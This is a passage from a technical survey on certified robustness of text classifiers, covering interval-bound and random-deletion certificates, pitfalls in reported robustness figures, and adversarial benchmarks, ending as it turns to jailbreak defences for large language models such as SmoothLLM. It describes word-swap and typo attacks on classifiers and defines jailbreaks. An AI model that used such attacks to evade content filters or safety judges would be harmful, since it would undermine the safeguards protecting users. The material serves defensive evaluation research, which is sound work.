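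They trace the failure to two problems with the bounds that interval bounds don't have, discontinuity and sensitivity. CROWN's bounds are discontinuous because it puts a straight line under each ReLU and chooses between two lines according to the input range. For a range of [−1, 0.99] it uses the line *y* = 0, so the lower bound on the output is 0. For [−1, 1.01] it uses *y* = *x*, and the lower bound drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the training loss jump, and the gradients don't reflect that jump. Sensitivity means that the bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way.

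For images, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes interval-based methods as the state of the art, although they still greatly reduce clean accuracy. Newer versions combine the interval loss with the loss on attacked inputs, or carry only a small box around the attacked input through the network. Kaulen and colleagues automatically tuned each method for both clean and certified accuracy. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published results on both measures, so poor tuning caused part of the published loss of accuracy. They also found that recent progress had been smaller than earlier papers suggested. The text experiments of 2019 may have similar room for improvement, but measuring it would require repeating the search on text.

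### What interval proofs can express

Better training cannot prevent the loss of accuracy if no network is both accurate and certifiable. The function 1 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals 1 − |*x*|, is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so it correctly separates a positive point at 0 from negative points at −2 and 2. For inputs between −0.9 and 0.9, its true minimum is 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLU terms separately, as if both could reach 0.9 at once, and gives a minimum of −0.8. It can prove the label of the point at 0 only for changes smaller than 0.5.

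*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. For three points on a line with alternating labels, no ReLU network of any shape allows interval proofs right up to the edges where the classes meet. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart and each needs a proof for changes of up to α, no such network allows all the proofs when there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points (nine for α = 0.5), even though some of these networks are robust on those points.

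Baader and others showed that networks with interval proofs can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, a result cited by both Jovanović and colleagues and Mirman and colleagues. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) concerns the same question for networks that compute with rounded numbers, as real ones do. Baader and others' result is compatible with the negative results because an approximation can leave a narrow gap between classes, while the three-point theorem allows no gap. Interval proofs therefore do not rule out accurate certified classifiers when classes are well separated, though the networks may have to be deep or very large.

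### Information lost to random deletion

Voting methods lose accuracy in a different way. Under the formula for random deletion, a certificate against *r* substitutions needs $p^r$ above one half, where *p* is the deletion rate. A text of *n* words then keeps, on average, fewer than

$$n\left(1 - 2^{-1/r}\right) \approx 0.69\,\frac{n}{r}$$

words per copy. The number of surviving words thus depends mainly on the share of the text that the attacker may edit. To certify edits to 5% of the words, the classifier has to work with about 14 words per copy at most, and for 10% with about seven, whatever the length of the text.

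Deletion does the most damage when meaning depends on a combination of words. If each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, both words of "not good" remain in 1% of copies, while "good" remains without "not" in 9%. If nothing else in the review indicates its sentiment, nine in ten of the copies that contain "good" make a negative review look positive.

This example also involves conflicting labels, because a single edit, removing "not", reverses the opinion. No correct classifier could have a certificate against that edit, but an ordinary classifier could still label "not good" correctly without one. A voting classifier deletes words from every text at the same rate, so it can also get the label wrong.

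### Which explanation fits the evidence from text

For synonym swaps, the evidence mostly suggests that loose proofs cause the loss of accuracy. In 2019 experiments by Huang and colleagues on film-review sentences, adversarial training did not reduce clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy came within two points of that of certified training. The task and the synonym list can therefore explain little of the clean accuracy that certified training lost.

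The voting method SAFER suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. With a CNN on IMDB, its clean accuracy was about seven points higher than that of the interval-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues, and its certified accuracy was no lower. The two experiments used different synonym lists, so the comparison is rough. Conflicting labels may still explain why neither method certifies some reviews.

The evidence on typos is less clear. Adversarial training again reduced clean accuracy little or not at all, but it gave less robustness than certified training, and far less for three typos in film-review sentences. In that test, no network was both as accurate as the ordinary one and highly robust. This could reflect a real conflict between accuracy and robustness, or only the weak attack used in training. One changed character seldom reverses the opinion a text expresses, so the 20-point loss with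 LipsLev probably comes from its strict limit on the network's sensitivity.

The best explanation for the accuracy lost under random deletion is that deleting words removes information about the correct label. Raising AdaptDel's deletion rate reduced clean accuracy far more on Yelp than on spam, although the model and method were the same. A star rating depends on subtler differences in wording than a spam label does.

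An experiment on short sentences could test whether clean accuracy falls because the interval bound is loose or because some synonym swaps change the correct label. Film-review sentences have few enough variants under three swaps for a small network to train on the exact worst case instead of the bound. If clean accuracy recovered, the loose bound was the cause. Researchers could also ask readers to remove every swap that changes the label, then retrain with the shorter list. A recovery at that point would indicate that conflicting labels were the cause.

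Researchers could measure label conflicts without training anything, by listing all pairs of sentences that have different labels but share a permitted variant. No classifier can be robustly correct on both sentences in such a pair. The fewest robust errors any classifier could make on the dataset is therefore the smallest number of sentences that must be removed so that no such pair remains.

Researchers could test for lost information by running a voting classifier on the same sentences at several deletion rates and comparing its clean accuracy with that of the network trained on the exact worst case. Repeating the comparison with training sets of different sizes would show how much of the accuracy loss more data removes. If accuracy were still lower after training on the exact worst case with a corrected substitution list and plenty of data, fragile evidence would be the most likely cause.

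## What the reported robustness numbers mean

Besides certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, papers on text classifiers use several other measures of robustness. Each leaves something out, and two of them can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

The attack success rate leaves out clean accuracy. If a classifier has clean accuracy *c* and an attack succeeds on a share *s* of the texts it had labelled correctly, its accuracy under attack is

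$$c\,(1-s)$$

A classifier with 60% clean accuracy and a 5% attack success rate gets 57% of texts right under attack. One with 90% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate gets 72% right, even though its attack success rate is four times as high.

Certified accuracy at radius *r*, written CA(*r*), is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for at least *r* edits. It falls as *r* grows, so its value at one radius is a poor guide to its value at another. If misclassified texts count as having radius zero, as in the AdaptDel results of Huang and colleagues, the median certified radius is the largest *r* for which CA(*r*) is at least 50%, and the mean is CA(1) + CA(2) + CA(3) and so on.

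A classifier can have a high median certified radius even if it misclassifies almost half of the texts. Suppose 51% of the emails in a test set are legitimate, and a filter marks every email as legitimate, so it catches no spam. Its votes are always unanimous, so at a deletion rate of 99% the CERT-ED proof gives every email a radius of 68 words. The filter's median certified radius is therefore 68, while the highest median that CERT-ED reached on real emails was 25. The filter's mean is about 35, which is also higher than any real classifier achieved on those emails.

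On Yelp reviews, the median region size is zero for every voting method in the AdaptDel experiments, so the results table gives a quartile instead. The paper calls it the first quartile, but when the median size is zero, the first quartile is zero too. The positive figures must be the upper quartile, which only a quarter of the reviews reach.

Huang and colleagues also measure how well the radii adapt to text length, using the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of radii and the distribution of lengths. This measure compares the shapes of the two distributions without matching each radius to its own text, so a method that gave the largest radii to the shortest texts could still score well.

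### Counting texts instead of edits

Another measure is the number of texts in the certified region. For a text of *n* words and a vocabulary of *V* words, an attacker can replace any of the *n* words or insert a new one in any of *n* + 1 gaps. The order of the edits doesn't matter, and deletions add comparatively few texts, so the number of texts within *r* edits is roughly

$$\frac{\bigl((2n+1)V\bigr)^r}{r!}$$

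For a 200-word email and a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives:

| Edits covered | Texts in the region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^7 |
| 2 | 10^14 |
| 6 | 10^41 |
| 11 | 10^73 |

Each extra edit multiplies the number of texts in the certified region by millions. The AdaptDel abstract reports that the median size of this region increased by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The largest gain over CERT-ED is on the SpamAssassin emails, where AdaptDel+ raised the median from about 10^39 texts to 10^73. By the formula, that is five or six extra edits, so an attacker would need to make almost twice as many changes. This is a useful gain, but a much smaller one than 34 orders of magnitude sounds.

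On IMDB, AdaptDel+ has a larger mean radius than CERT-ED but a smaller median certified region (10^14.0 texts against 10^14.5). Both medians correspond to about two edits.

Huang and colleagues count the texts each certificate covers so that they can compare certificates for different kinds of edit. RanMASK's certificates, for example, don't cover even one inserted word. Leaving out insertions only halves the number of choices at each edit, so over six edits the certified region is about 64 times smaller. That is less than two orders of magnitude out of 41, so the two methods look almost equal on a logarithmic scale despite the difference in what they cover.

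The count also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary would make a region of 11 edits about 2,000 times larger without any change to the classifier. Most of the extra texts would contain random words that no attacker would use.

### Correct out of how many

Bouri and colleagues write in their abstract that penalising curvature as well as sensitivity improves "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4%. That figure is a difference in accuracy under attack, not in certified accuracy. The attack, PSO, searches for damaging combinations of word swaps, and the model is a CNN that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Its accuracy under PSO was 90.7% with the new method, S-GBT, and 67.3% with the earlier growth-bound method.

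The two percentages appear to have different denominators. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack over 1,000 test inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Their CNN has a clean accuracy of 63.3% and an accuracy under attack of 90.7%, so under attack it gets about 57% of all inputs right (0.633 × 0.907). Bouri and Saoud, who introduced the earlier method, describe their sample as 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, which would include some the model misclassified before the attack.

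The earlier table supports this reading. It lists the interval-trained CNN at 76.0% on IMDB under the genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured for their own version on 1,000 random reviews, including those it misclassified. If the 76.0% were based only on correctly classified reviews, it should have been closer to 75.0 / 81, or 93%.

Assuming that the earlier figures do cover all inputs, the results for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers under PSO are:

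| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Published accuracy under attack (%) | Correct under attack, of all inputs (%) | Correct under attack, of those correct before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth bounds | 72.8 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 92.4 |
| Adversarial training (ATFL) | 72.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 86.2 |
| S-GBT | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 90.7 |
| Interval bounds | 63.1 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 86.8 |

S-GBT leads growth bounds by 23.4 points in the published column but trails by about 10 points when both are measured on all inputs. It also trails slightly on inputs classified correctly before the attack. The two papers cover 12 combinations of network, dataset and attack. Measured on all inputs, S-GBT is less accurate in all 12, although the three gaps for the LSTM on film reviews are small enough to be due to chance. On inputs classified correctly before the attack, it leads in only one combination, by 0.4 points.

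If the earlier figures had also excluded misclassified inputs, growth bounds would get only 49% of all inputs right (0.728 × 0.673), and S-GBT would keep its lead. The reversal therefore depends on how Bouri and Saoud chose their sample, although the IMDB comparison makes their description of it credible.

Readers can sometimes infer the denominator from the figures. The AdaptDel paper defines robust accuracy over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. But every accuracy in its table of attack results is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits a denominator of all 200 test texts. On IMDB, for example, the table lists 86.0% before one attack and 66.0% after it. These are 172 and 132 of the 200 reviews, whereas 66.0% of 172 is not a whole number.

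### Sampling error

A test on *n* randomly chosen texts measures an accuracy *p* with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for a measured value near 75% is about 1.9 percentage points with 500 texts and 1.4 with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the interval around a measured 75% is roughly 71% to 79% with 500 texts and 72% to 78% with 1,000. With the 200 texts used in the AdaptDel attack tests, it is 69% to 81%.

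Some published improvements are well within sampling error. Bouri and Saoud tested two CNNs on IMDB against PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. They report 76.3% accuracy for their CNN and 75.9% for the interval-trained one, but a test on 1,000 reviews cannot establish a gain of 0.4 points. Their 8.4-point gain under the PSO attack is too large to be due to sampling error.

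Testing two classifiers on the same texts gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples. Suppose that, out of 1,000 reviews, classifier A is right and B wrong on 60, while B is right and A wrong on 40. A leads by 2 percentage points, and the standard error of that lead is about √100 / 1,000, or 1 point. With separate samples of 1,000 reviews, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. Researchers need the result for each review to calculate the smaller error, because total scores don't show how often the classifiers disagree.

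The standard error accounts for the choice of test texts but not for differences between training runs, which can be larger than the gap between two methods.

### One method with two certified accuracies

Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with their interval-trained CNN. Ye and colleagues used the same method as a baseline for SAFER and certified 79.74%. The 5.5-point gap is about three times its standard error, so the choice of test reviews is unlikely to explain it.

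The two papers build their synonym lists differently. Jia and colleagues allow each word at most eight neighbours, which they filter with a language model. Ye and colleagues adjust the word vectors in an extra step, then accept every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that of the original word. The second rule doesn't limit the number of synonyms, but it may require them to be closer, so the definitions alone don't show which attacker has more options.

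Ye and colleagues also retrained the network, so the list may not be the only cause of the gap. Researchers could separate the two effects by certifying one trained network with each list.

The difference matters when comparing SAFER with interval bounds. SAFER's own CNN certified 81.16% of reviews. It appears to lead by 7 points when compared with the 74.2% in the original interval-bounds paper, but it leads the baseline that used the same list by only 1.4 points.

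Attacks also take their substitute words from different lists. PWWS, for example, uses WordNet, while PSO uses HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. In Bouri and Saoud's experiments on IMDB, the growth-bound CNN scored 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under PSO. The higher score under PSO could mean that its search was weaker or that HowNet offered fewer harmful substitutes.

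The classifier can do worse against someone who can try all three attacks than any single column shows. If each attack breaks a different 10% of the reviews, every column shows a loss of 10 points, but the three attacks together break 30%. To measure accuracy against all three, a researcher can count a review as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack.

### Attack budgets

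An attack with a larger budget of queries or time can find every adversarial example that it would find with a smaller budget, and possibly more. Limiting the budget therefore tends to make a classifier look more robust than it is. The accuracy measured under a limited attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a looser one.

Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack with 60 altered reviews for 40 rounds. If the attack tries up to eight substitutes for one word in each altered review, it makes at most 480 queries per round and about 19,000 in total. Huang and colleagues allowed 3,000 queries per text in their attacks on AdaptDel, a limit that would end the genetic search after about six rounds. Their attacks need fewer queries than a genetic search. But with 50 substitutes per word, a review of average length has 11,550 possible one-word changes, so 3,000 queries cannot test them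 all.

They also stopped each attack after two hours and counted a timeout as a success for the defence. Suppose a classifier gets 170 of 200 texts right before an attack. The attack succeeds on 60 of these, fails on 90 and runs out of time on 20. Counting timeouts as robust gives an accuracy of 55%, but with more time the attack might have lowered it to 45%. A time limit also favours slow classifiers, because the attacker can query them fewer times in two hours.

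Attacking a voting classifier takes extra computation because every query requires many runs of the model. Huang and colleagues therefore used 100 copies per vote in these tests, compared with 5,000 for certification, which made the votes noisier. Before any attack, AdaptDel scored between 86.0% and 89.0% on IMDB in the five tests, while a classifier without voting scored 94.0% every time. The constant 94.0% suggests that all five tests used the same 200 reviews and that AdaptDel's scores varied because each test drew new copies. Some attacks may also have succeeded only because of which copies were drawn. Researchers could check this by repeating the vote with more copies.

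### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. A standard attack can fail because the defence disrupts its search, even when another method could easily find texts that cause errors.

Cullen and colleagues describe the resulting cycle of attacks and defences in image classification. Adversarial training countered attacks that took one gradient step, so researchers developed attacks that took several. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, countered those until new attacks defeated it too. At each stage, accuracy under the older attacks overstated the models' robustness.

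Voting can also disrupt an attack's search for word swaps, as TextFooler's results against SAFER suggest, because a single swap barely changes a one-sided vote. An adaptive attacker could choose swaps using the average of the model's raw scores, which would provide a useful signal, and then test the result on the vote, because the certificate applies to the voting classifier.

Attacks prepared against a different model, as in the Text-CRS test, are weaker still because they are not adapted to the defence. They test whether existing adversarial examples still work, but not how hard it is to find new ones.

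Certificates can help an attacker. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate shows where adversarial examples cannot be. A spammer who learns that an email has a certified radius of six edits can skip every version with six or fewer. The researchers recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and they dispute the common view that a larger radius means more work for the attacker. An evaluation of a system that publishes its certificates should therefore let the attacker use them.

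### What a reader needs to know to compare two results

- Whether each figure comes from a proof or an attack and, for a statistical proof, its confidence level and the number of copies.
- The exact perturbation set, including the synonym list and any filter, or the number and type of edits.
- The clean accuracy of the same trained model.
- Whether the percentage covers all test texts or only those classified correctly before the attack.
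- The number of test texts, how the researchers chose them, and how many times they trained the model.
- For certificates, the accuracy at several radii and the radius assigned to misclassified texts.
- For attacks, the limits on edits, substitutes per word, queries and time, and how the researchers counted timeouts.
- Whether the attack targeted the defended model itself, and whether it could see labels, scores, gradients or certificates.

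## How robustness benchmarks for text are built

Robustness results are easier to compare when they come from the same test, which fixes the texts, permitted changes and scoring rules. Researchers build these tests in four main ways. They run attack software on an existing dataset, reuse a saved set of altered texts, ask people to write texts that fool a model, or write templates and small edits that each test one ability. For certified methods, a separate competition compares the tools that produce the proofs.

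### Running attacks on an existing dataset

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented free software for running published attacks. Morris and Lifland also led a re-examination of synonym attacks that year. They found attacks hard to compare because researchers had tested them on different texts and models, and because recoding someone else's attack from a paper often introduced errors.

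TextAttack builds every attack from four parts. For TextFooler they are:

- Goal: make the classifier give any wrong label.
- Allowed changes: replace a word with one of its neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, which keep antonyms apart.
- Constraints: the two words must have similar vectors and be the same part of speech, the whole text must stay similar according to a sentence encoder, and function words must stay as they are.
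- Search: rank the words by how much they matter to the prediction, then replace them one at a time, starting with the most important.

In one example, the attack changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier went from 99% confidence in "positive" to 100% confidence in "negative".

The allowed changes and the constraints together define the perturbation set, and the search determines how thoroughly the attack explores it. A better search gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy over that set, but changing a constraint changes the set itself, so the test measures a different robust accuracy. Like TextFooler, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues swaps words using counter-fitted vectors, but the two attacks differ in both constraints and search, so either could explain a gap between their success rates. *Token-Modification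 Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts published attacks by the same four parts.

Shared software also prevents some small mistakes. Attack programs that work on tokenized text sometimes replace part of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack avoids this by keeping the original text.

A test with only one attack can still pick the wrong model. Morris and colleagues trained a small network on 3,000 film-review sentences, with and without adversarial training, and measured its accuracy in per cent:

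| Training | Unaltered text | TextFooler | DeepWordBug (character edits) | HotFlip (word swaps) | Typo attack by Pruthi and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 64.6 | 59.0 |
| Against DeepWordBug, 75 passes | 73.2 | 13.4 | 44.7 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| Against TextFooler, 20 passes | 61.9 | 29.6 | 40.1 | 55.8 | 52.6 |

The network trained against TextFooler does best under TextFooler but worst under HotFlip and the typo attack, largely because it makes many more mistakes on unaltered text.

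### How the ranking of defences changes

Li and colleagues used TextAttack for their 2021 benchmark of defences. They limited the share of words an attack could change. They also allowed at most 50 substitutes per word, because allowing more barely reduced accuracy under attack any further. The original and altered texts had to have a similarity score of at least 0.84, and attacks could make up to 50 queries for each word in the text, or about 10,400 for an average film review. They left out the genetic attack and PSO, which were slow and did poorly within the query limit.

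The table shows some of their results for BERT on AG News topic classification, as percentage accuracy under attack. DNE and ASCC are forms of adversarial training that cover the region between a word's synonyms. In the first two columns, the voting methods SAFER and RanMASK average the model's raw scores, and no defence has access to the attacker's synonym list.

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextFooler, defender has the attacker's list | TextFooler, with votes instead of averages |
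|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 | – | – |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | – | – |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9 | 49.5 | – | 47.9 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 42.4 | 44.9 | – |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 32.7 | 39.0 | – |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5 | – | – | 68.6 |

FreeLB++ ranks first of the 11 defences under TextFooler but seventh under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK ranks first. SAFER, DNE and ASCC all do worse than the 90% version of RanMASK under TextFooler, but better than it when given the attacker's synonyms. The ranking also depends on the dataset. On IMDB, SAFER beats RanMASK by 17.5 points under TextFooler.

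With votes instead of averages, SAFER moves ahead of both versions of RanMASK, and the version that masks 5% of the words overtakes the one that masks 90% and looks much stronger. But the 5% version masks too few words to certify a text against even one change, so a benchmark based on certificates would rank the 90% version higher.

Li and colleagues also invented one of the methods they tested, FreeLB++. It modifies FreeLB, an existing method that perturbs word vectors during training, by adding more search steps and removing the usual limit on the size of the perturbation. Because FreeLB++ was their own method, they had more reason to find good settings for it than for the other methods.

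### Reusing a filtered set of altered texts

Attack software does not guarantee that a text's original label is still correct after the text is altered. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection to TextAttack and OpenAttack, a similar package from 2020. It cited an earlier finding that over a third of the altered texts could have the wrong label, an error that makes models look less robust than they are.

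AdvGLUE is a fixed set of 4,978 test items based on GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. It covers five of them: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and three tasks about whether one text follows from or answers another. The 14 methods used to build it include misspelling words, swapping synonyms, rephrasing sentences, and adding distractions such as a random web link. Some of the items come from earlier tests that people wrote by hand.

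Wang and colleagues chose the machine-made items by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if all three misclassified it and no more than 15% of its words had been changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

According to the abstract, around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The analysis inside the paper gives a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, mostly because they failed to fool all three models or changed too many words. Annotators disagreed on 30% to 40% of the rest and gave another 20% to 30% a different label. People therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the texts they saw, or roughly 10 to 28 of every 100 that the attacks produced. The rejection rate among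 the texts people saw is still high, and it agrees with the other human studies of synonym attacks.

Some odd items got through anyway. One replaces "influenced" with "infected" in the question "What people who you've never met have influenced your life the most?", but the benchmark still labels it as equivalent to a question about influence.

| Model | Average score on the original tasks (%) | Average score on AdvGLUE (%) |
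|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

These are the large version of each model as of 2021. ELECTRA had the best score on the original tasks and the second worst on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than random guessing on every AdvGLUE task, which is possible because the selection favoured texts that fool BERT.

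An AdvGLUE score does not estimate a model's robust accuracy, because the benchmark includes only texts for which the attacks yielded a valid item. Suppose they yield one for only 60 of 1,000 texts. A model that gets half of those items wrong scores 50%, although it has been shown to fail on only 30 of the 1,000 texts. A new attack aimed at that model might make it fail on hundreds of the others. The score could therefore be above or below the true robust accuracy.

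The two benchmarks also give different results for defences. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, FreeLB and another method, InfoBERT, each raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by more than 12 points. On AdvGLUE, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's average by 0.3 points and InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2. The base models and tasks differ, so these results don't contradict each other. FreeLB's small average gain on AdvGLUE includes a 17-point gain on one task about whether a text follows from another, and a 19-point loss on part of a second task of the same kind.

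### Texts that people write to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues built Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, in 2020 by asking people to write pairs of texts that a model would misclassify. The model classifies the second text as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs, and people tried to write pairs that the new model would misclassify.

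In one AdvGLUE item, the first text describes a Slovakian fashion model who appeared on the cover of Vogue Italia twice in a row, and the second says that she lives in Italy. The first text neither supports nor contradicts the second, but the language models that Wang and colleagues used to build AdvGLUE answered "contradicts". AdvGLUE includes 193 items from ANLI, and none of the ten models tested got more than 29% of them right, while guessing would get about 33%.

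The people who write ANLI items can invent problems that no word-swapping program would produce. But an ANLI item has no unaltered version to compare it with, so a low score doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the question is hard. Wang and colleagues add that writers tend to reuse the same tricks to save effort, which narrows what the items cover.

Dynabench, an online platform that opened in 2020, turned the writing of adversarial tests into a continuing process. People write items meant to fool a model running on the site and see at once whether it made a mistake. Researchers can replace the model when a better one appears, so new items don't stay tied to an old model's weaknesses. However, scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the items change along with the model.

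### Templates and small edits

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and others published in 2020, starts from a list of abilities a model should have. For each ability, the tester writes templates that a program fills in to make many test cases. For example, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" tests whether a sentiment classifier handles the order of events. The correct label is "positive", but the models used to build AdvGLUE predicted "negative".

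Developers can use the results to see what to fix. On AdvGLUE's CheckList items, which test negation and the order of events, T5 scored 69% and BERT 16%. Their scores were much closer on TextFooler's synonym swaps, at 60% and 42%. A high score is less informative, because a model can learn to handle one sentence pattern and still misread the same idea in other words. Language experts also have to write the templates, which rarely carry over from one task to another.

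Gardner and others proposed contrast sets in 2020. An expert makes a small edit to a test item, usually one that changes the correct answer, such as changing "the acting was really dull" to "the acting was really brilliant". The model passes if it gets both the original and the edited text right.

Contrast sets test whether a classifier wrongly keeps the same answer when a small edit changes the correct label, which is the opposite of the mistake that certificates rule out. If two sentences differ by one word and have different labels, a classifier certified on the first against any one-word change cannot label both correctly, and neither can one that always answers "positive". Researchers who report certified accuracy could therefore add a contrast set to check that a model is not ignoring changes that matter.

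### A competition for proofs

None of these four kinds of test measures certified accuracy. Researchers have compared proof tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each task consists of a fixed network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the network's output should have. The tool has to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region, or find an input that breaks it. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

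One of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, safeNLP, concerns text. Its designers include Casadio and colleagues, who described the gap between regions of vector space and real sentences. Its two datasets cover people asking whether they are talking to a machine and medical queries. For each sentence of the relevant class, the designers produced reworded and misspelled versions, used a sentence encoder to turn all of them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing those points. The task is to prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to that class.

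Two tools, α,β-CROWN (the overall winner) and Vibecheck, solved all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple also found all 662 counterexamples, but only 161 of the proofs. The benchmark can still expose weak proof methods, but it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

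These results provide little evidence of how robust text classifiers are. The counterexamples are points in a box, and most may not match any sentence. The proofs cover only the small network of about 4,000 parameters, not the much larger encoder that turns sentences into numbers. If the encoder places a new rewording outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it. Every task requires the same class, so a network that always chose that class would pass them all. The competition compares tools on networks that others have trained, so it wasn't meant to show which classifier is best.

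### Where voting methods fit

The VNN-COMP format doesn't suit randomized smoothing, though the rules don't ban it. A smoothing certificate applies to the network's vote over many random copies of an input, while the competition is about verifying properties of the network itself. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes ordinary verification as a yes-or-no problem and smoothing as a way to get an answer that holds with high probability.

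Probabilistic answers as such are acceptable in practice. Two entrants, NNV and n2v, include statistical methods of another kind. If a tool's answer is wrong with probability *e*, its expected score for the task is

$$10(1-e) - 150e$$

This is positive whenever *e* is below 1/16. A tool that is 95% sure would gain two points on average by answering.

The organisers also can't check most claims that a property holds. They count such a claim as wrong if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks this way, although it only samples points and its developer describes its claims of safety as unsound. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

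For image classifiers, *SoK* (2020) tabulates exact methods and smoothing separately. It counts an image as not robust if the exact methods fail to verify it within 60 seconds, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound. Casadio and colleagues leave smoothing out of their study of text because they cover only methods without randomness.

There seems to be no shared leaderboard for certified text classifiers. safeNLP was introduced because researchers had not agreed on a common benchmark for verifying text models, and Cullen and colleagues made a similar complaint about certification in general. Anyone choosing between an interval-trained classifier and a smoothed one has to rely on papers that reran older methods, as Ye and colleagues did with interval bounds.

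A leaderboard would need to fix the proof tool and its running time as well as the dataset and the permitted changes, because certified accuracy depends on them too. In one of the competition's image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of the test images for one network and ran out of time on another 14.3%. The network's robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.6%, and a faster tool might raise its certified accuracy without any change to the network.

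### Old attacks and leaked answers

A saved set of attacks becomes a less reliable test as the models used to create it become outdated. If a new model scores well on AdvGLUE, it may be more robust than BERT, or it may just have different weaknesses. ELECTRA's low score shows that the items could fool a model that wasn't used to create them, but ELECTRA was from the same period as BERT and RoBERTa. Running the attacks again on the new model is a better test, but it can take thousands of queries per text, which requires a lot of compute for a large model.

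Some recent work still uses the old set-up. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark included tests of BERT against the TextFooler and TextBugger attacks. The 2026 tests of current models instead make small edits to the questions in existing benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues used random typos, so their results measure accuracy on ordinary messy text. An attacker who chose the typos could probably push that accuracy lower. Neither that study nor *Brittlebench* by Romanou and colleagues provides a certified lower bound to compare with these results.

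Leaked test items are harder to deal with. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Wang and colleagues keep AdvGLUE's test set secret and ask participants to upload their models to a server for scoring, which companies with closed models are unlikely to do. But they made the machine-altered items from GLUE's development sets, whose questions and labels are public.

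A model that has memorised a review and its label may recognise the review with a few words changed and answer from memory. Alterations that keep the correct label therefore give little protection against memorisation, and fresh attacks on the same public reviews have the same weakness. Contrast sets are safer because their edits change the correct label, so a model that repeats the memorised label gets the edited version wrong. Newly written texts are safer still.

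Benchmarks for certified text classifiers rely heavily on film reviews and news topics. The designers of safeNLP found that IMDB was the most common dataset in earlier work on verifying text models, and that none of the datasets in that work involved a safety-critical use. Work on random deletion has since covered spam and malware, where attackers have an obvious motive. The choice of task can change the conclusion, because random deletion lowers accuracy by very different amounts on spam detection and star-rating prediction.

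## Guarantees for large language models

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that its label stays the same. A chatbot's reply has no label, and its wording may vary even when the prompt is unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose another property that should stay the same, usually whether the reply is harmful.

The threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) assume a judge that labels every reply as either objectionable or not. The judge can be a person, a second language model, a trained classifier or a program that looks for set phrases. Any guarantee about these labels depends on the judge's accuracy. For example, models often replied to badly garbled prompts by saying that the question made no sense, and several commonly used judges counted that harmless reply as a jailbreak.

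Published guarantees for language models fall into three groups:

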